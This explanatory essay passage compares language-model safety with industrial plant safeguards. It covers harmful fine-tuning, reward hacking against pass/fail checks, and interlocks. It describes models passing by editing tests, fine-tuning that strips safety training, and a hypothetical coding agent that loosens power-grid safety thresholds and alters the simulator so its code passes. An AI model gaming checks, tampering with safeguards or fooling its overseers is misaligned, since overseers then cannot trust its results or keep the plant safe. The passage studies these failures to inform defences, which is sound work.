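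Further training can easily undo safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safe model on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. If the 1.5% applied equally to every harmful request, a model could comply with half of them at a divergence of 1.4 nats per reply, and with all of them at 4.2 nats. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, full compliance adds only 0.004 nats to the average over all prompts. A developer who monitors only that average could miss the complete loss of safety training.

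To prevent this, Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning objective that limits changes in the opening tokens, which they report can make such attacks less effective. They also trained models on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that safety depends less on the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages to make them less likely to produce the tokens of unsafe replies. The effect was about three times that of standard training overall, and 2.7 times between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal activity of safety-trained models still signals harmful content deep into a response, most clearly when researchers insert the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. Developers could use that signal to stop a harmful reply that has already begun.

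### Rewards with less to exploit

If the reward is a pass-or-fail check, even a very strong optimizer has less to exploit. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li and Pandey, 2026) points out that, because all accepted answers earn the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty has the same proportion of cheats among its accepted answers as the reference. Suppose the reference solves a programming task 30% of the time, passes by editing the test 3% of the time, and otherwise fails. One accepted answer in 11 is a cheat, so the best policy never cheats more than about 9% of the time, however weak the penalty.

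On a harder task, the reference policy might find a real solution once in 100,000 attempts and cheat once in 10,000. Ten of every 11 accepted answers are cheats, and with a weak enough penalty the best policy cheats about 91% of the time. Developers need harder tasks to improve stronger models, so this problem may grow with capability even if the checks don't get worse.

Real training can also change the proportion of cheats. A single network answers every prompt, so a cheat it learns on one prompt can spread to others. Li and Pandey found that cheating was more common at the end of training when the check accepted the same wrong response on most prompts than when it did so on few. Whether cheating rose above its original rate depended on the size of the training updates. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the result depended on the initial share of cheating. At 50%, correctness fell throughout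 training even as the check accepted more answers, while at 10% both rose.

Better checks help, but overly lenient ones are a particular risk. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) degraded an exact check in seven ways. In every repeated run, training against one over-lenient version produced a lower true reward than training against the exact check. A second lenient version did more damage.

For learned rewards, developers can average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are independent and average zero, the result approaches that of training on the true reward as models are added. Errors that all the models share remain, no matter how many the developers add. Stricter measures of divergence, such as a cap on the likelihood ratio, also have limits. If the cap is loose enough to make certain an improvement that has a one-in-a-billion chance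 under the reference policy, it also allows an accident that has a one-in-a-million chance to happen every time.

### What limits the worst case in a plant

To prevent explosions, plant engineers use protections that don't depend on the controller's training. The simplest is a fixed operating limit. For example, software or a mechanical stop can keep an air damper at least 20% open, even if the controller signals it to close completely.

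An interlock blocks or forces an action when a measurement reaches a set value, such as closing a tank's feed valve when the level reaches 90%. It triggers whether one extreme action or 1,440 slightly biased ones raised the level, so it can stop the slow drift that a limit on each decision misses.

For the most serious hazards, plants use safety instrumented systems, which typically have their own sensors, logic and shutdown valves. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, requires them to be separate enough from ordinary control that a fault there can't compromise them. It also grades them by reliability. At the second of its four levels, a rarely needed system may fail on average at most once in every 100 times it is needed. If a boiler needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, such a system limits the expected accident rate to one in 1,000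 years. A learned controller that can't alter the system can't make it less reliable, but it can make shutdowns necessary more often. If it runs the boiler so close to the limit that a shutdown is necessary every year, the expected rate rises to one accident in 100 years. Keeping the controller near familiar operation may make shutdowns necessary less often.

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), offer advice on adding AI to such plants in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They recommend safe operating bounds, a person in the loop when AI actively controls equipment, and thresholds for returning control to a system without AI. They also warn that problems with active control can escalate before operators notice them, so human supervision alone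 isn't enough. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

Engineers can also prevent a learned policy from controlling the valves directly. In a design described by Bloor and colleagues, the policy only sets a schedule of economic targets, and a model predictive controller carries out the schedule within the plant's constraints.

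If the learned controller misbehaves, the plant can fall back on its earlier controller or on manual operation. This works only if whoever takes over can recover from the current state. A controller tuned for 4.5% oxygen may oscillate at 1.5%, and a tank at 89% leaves an operator little time to react. A penalty that keeps the plant in familiar states therefore makes a safe handover more likely, though it can't rule out every bad action. Manual fallback also needs people who can still run the plant by hand. The agencies warn, as Bainbridge did, that reliance on automation erodes those skills.

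These protections cover only hazards that engineers foresaw and that instruments can measure. An interlock on pressure won't respond to slow wear inside a boiler tube. The protections also work only if the controller can't change them. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator to make its code still pass the tests.

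Language models have partial counterparts to these protections. Developers can restrict an agent's permissions, run it in an isolated environment, require a person to approve irreversible actions, and return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Like the stop on a damper, a working restriction on permissions doesn't depend on what the model has learned. But a conversation has no quantity like pressure that could trigger a shutdown. Whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning and on what the reader does with it, so a person or another model usually has to check it, and a strong optimizer may learn to fool either one.
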